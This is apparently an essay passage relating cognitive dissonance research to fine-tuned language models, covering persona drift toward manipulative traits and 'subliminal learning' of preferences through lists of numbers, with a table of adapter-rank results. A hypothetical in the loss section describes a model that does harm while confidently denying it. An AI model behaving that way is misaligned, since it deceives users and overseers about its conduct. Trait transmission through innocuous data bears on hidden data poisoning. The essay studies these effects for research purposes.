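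Of the 40 students in the second group, 29 later chose the print they had originally ranked 7th and 11 chose the one they had ranked 9th. Before choosing, the 29 had already moved their print from 2 places ahead of the other to an average of 3.14 ahead. The 11 had already moved theirs from 2 places behind to an average of 1.36 ahead. Across all 40, the print originally ranked 7th was still about 1.9 places ahead, so the average had hardly changed. Sorting the students by their later choice turned ordinary noise in the rankings into a spread of 1.75.

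Chen and Risen liken these students to amnesiacs, since they couldn't remember a choice they had not made. The amnesia experiment compared the chosen prints with other prints of similar rank, but this couldn't remove the artefact because nobody knew which of those other prints people would have chosen.

Choosing may still have had some real effect. In a second study with 100 students, who all expected to receive the print they chose, spread was 1.94 after choosing and 0.94 before. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi also argue that the theorem behind the criticism is wrong as Chen and Risen stated it, and that spread occurs even when people choose blindly. The amnesia result remains in doubt, though, because students showed spread even before they had chosen.

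*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with both orders. Twelve patients with memory impairment rated holiday destinations and chose between ones they had rated similarly. Their ratings spread a great deal when they rated the destinations again after choosing, as in 2001, but spread about as much when they did so before choosing. Choosing had an additional effect only when they remembered the choice correctly. The same was true of healthy people of similar age and of 20 younger adults.

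These patients had milder memory problems than people with severe amnesia and may have remembered the choices that mattered most to them. Still, this is better evidence than the earlier study provided. Chammat and colleagues think it supports self-perception theory, because people seem to adjust their preferences when they are asked to rate things again and recall what they chose.

If so, memory is part of the human process and has no counterpart in training. A fine-tuned model might instead estimate what it would do now and describe itself accordingly, but the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested were poor at this. A model that reads notes about its past conversations before describing itself would be closer to the woman at the station. Any change would then come from the notes in its context.

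### A loss with no term for discomfort

When developers fine-tune a model only on harmful replies, the loss includes the probabilities of those replies but not the probability of "I am harmless." Training may still change that probability because the same weights produce both kinds of reply, but if it rises, the loss contains nothing like Festinger's discomfort to push it back down.

Training on both statements makes this plainer. Suppose half the examples are harmful replies and half are the sentence "I am harmless" in answer to questions about the model's character. The total loss is

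−log p(harmful reply) − log p("I am harmless")

and it is lowest when the model does harm and denies it with complete certainty. A person in that position should feel the most dissonance, while the model has fitted its training data perfectly.

A developer could penalize inconsistency, such as a difference between a model's self-rated and measured harmfulness. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and retraining the trivia models lowered their self-rated harmfulness more than their measured harmfulness.

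A model may still act consistently because it learned to predict text in which people often do, not because it is responding to a contradiction.

Some developers do penalise a different inconsistency, between the model being trained and the model before training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning models on the same harmless material. They measured changes in persona with a questionnaire about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Enough ordinary supervised training increased the models' endorsement of these traits, and so did training with inoculation prompts. When training penalised departures from the original model's replies, they found no significant change at any amount of training.

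This penalty works against change of any kind. Dissonance is supposed to change someone's attitude after they have acted out of character, whereas the penalty makes it harder for the model to start acting out of character. The penalty isn't the main reason that reinforcement learning preserves skills, since Chen and colleagues mostly found similar results without it.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

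The couplings described so far mostly make sense to a reader. Bad advice suggests a bad adviser, and a claim to be conscious suggests views about how conscious beings deserve to be treated. But a reader would see no connection between lists of numbers and the liking for owls that passed through them. Cloud and colleagues reported couplings of this kind in 2025 and called them subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model on those numbers alone, the copy sometimes named that animal as its favourite.

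Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied how this happens. For each animal, they kept 10,000 lists containing only correctly formatted three-digit numbers, so the training data never mentioned animals. A person could not tell from "412, 533, 654" that the writer loved wolves. But the instruction to love wolves slightly changes which digits the first model tends to produce. Training the second copy on those digits changes its weights in a way that can also make "wolf" more likely. In the formula for small training steps, the gradients for the numbers and for "wolf" overlap, even though the numbers have nothing to do with wolves.

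The effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues trained adapters of different ranks; higher-rank adapters have more trainable values. The table shows the percentage of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves, which was 8.9 per cent before training. In each row, the same text came before the question in training and testing.

| Text before the question | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
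|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| "You are Claude…" | 46.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| "You are helpful." | 11.8% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Meaningless sentences | 8.8% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Training all the weights instead of an adapter eliminated the effect. The effect also mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. A model trained with a rank-32 adapter and the usual Qwen prompt mentioned wolves 50.4 per cent of the time when tested with that prompt, but 12.9 per cent of the time when tested with none.

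The preference seems to attach to the model's name because the name was a convenient cue present in both training and testing, not because the model has a self. Switching on the adapter only where the model read the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. But the effect for wolves was stronger when the prompt gave the model another company's name, and a name at the start of the user's message could work as well.

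Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on traits dependably, but their evidence comes mainly from small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service adjusts those models' weights.

Even a fragile effect matters for experiments on self-description, because many of them also train adapters and test models under the training prompt. If a model describes itself differently after training on another model's replies, the cause could be the meaning of the replies or the other model's choice of tokens. Researchers could test this by having an unrelated model paraphrase every reply and then repeating the training. The change should still appear if it depends on meaning, but not if it depends on the original model's choice of tokens.
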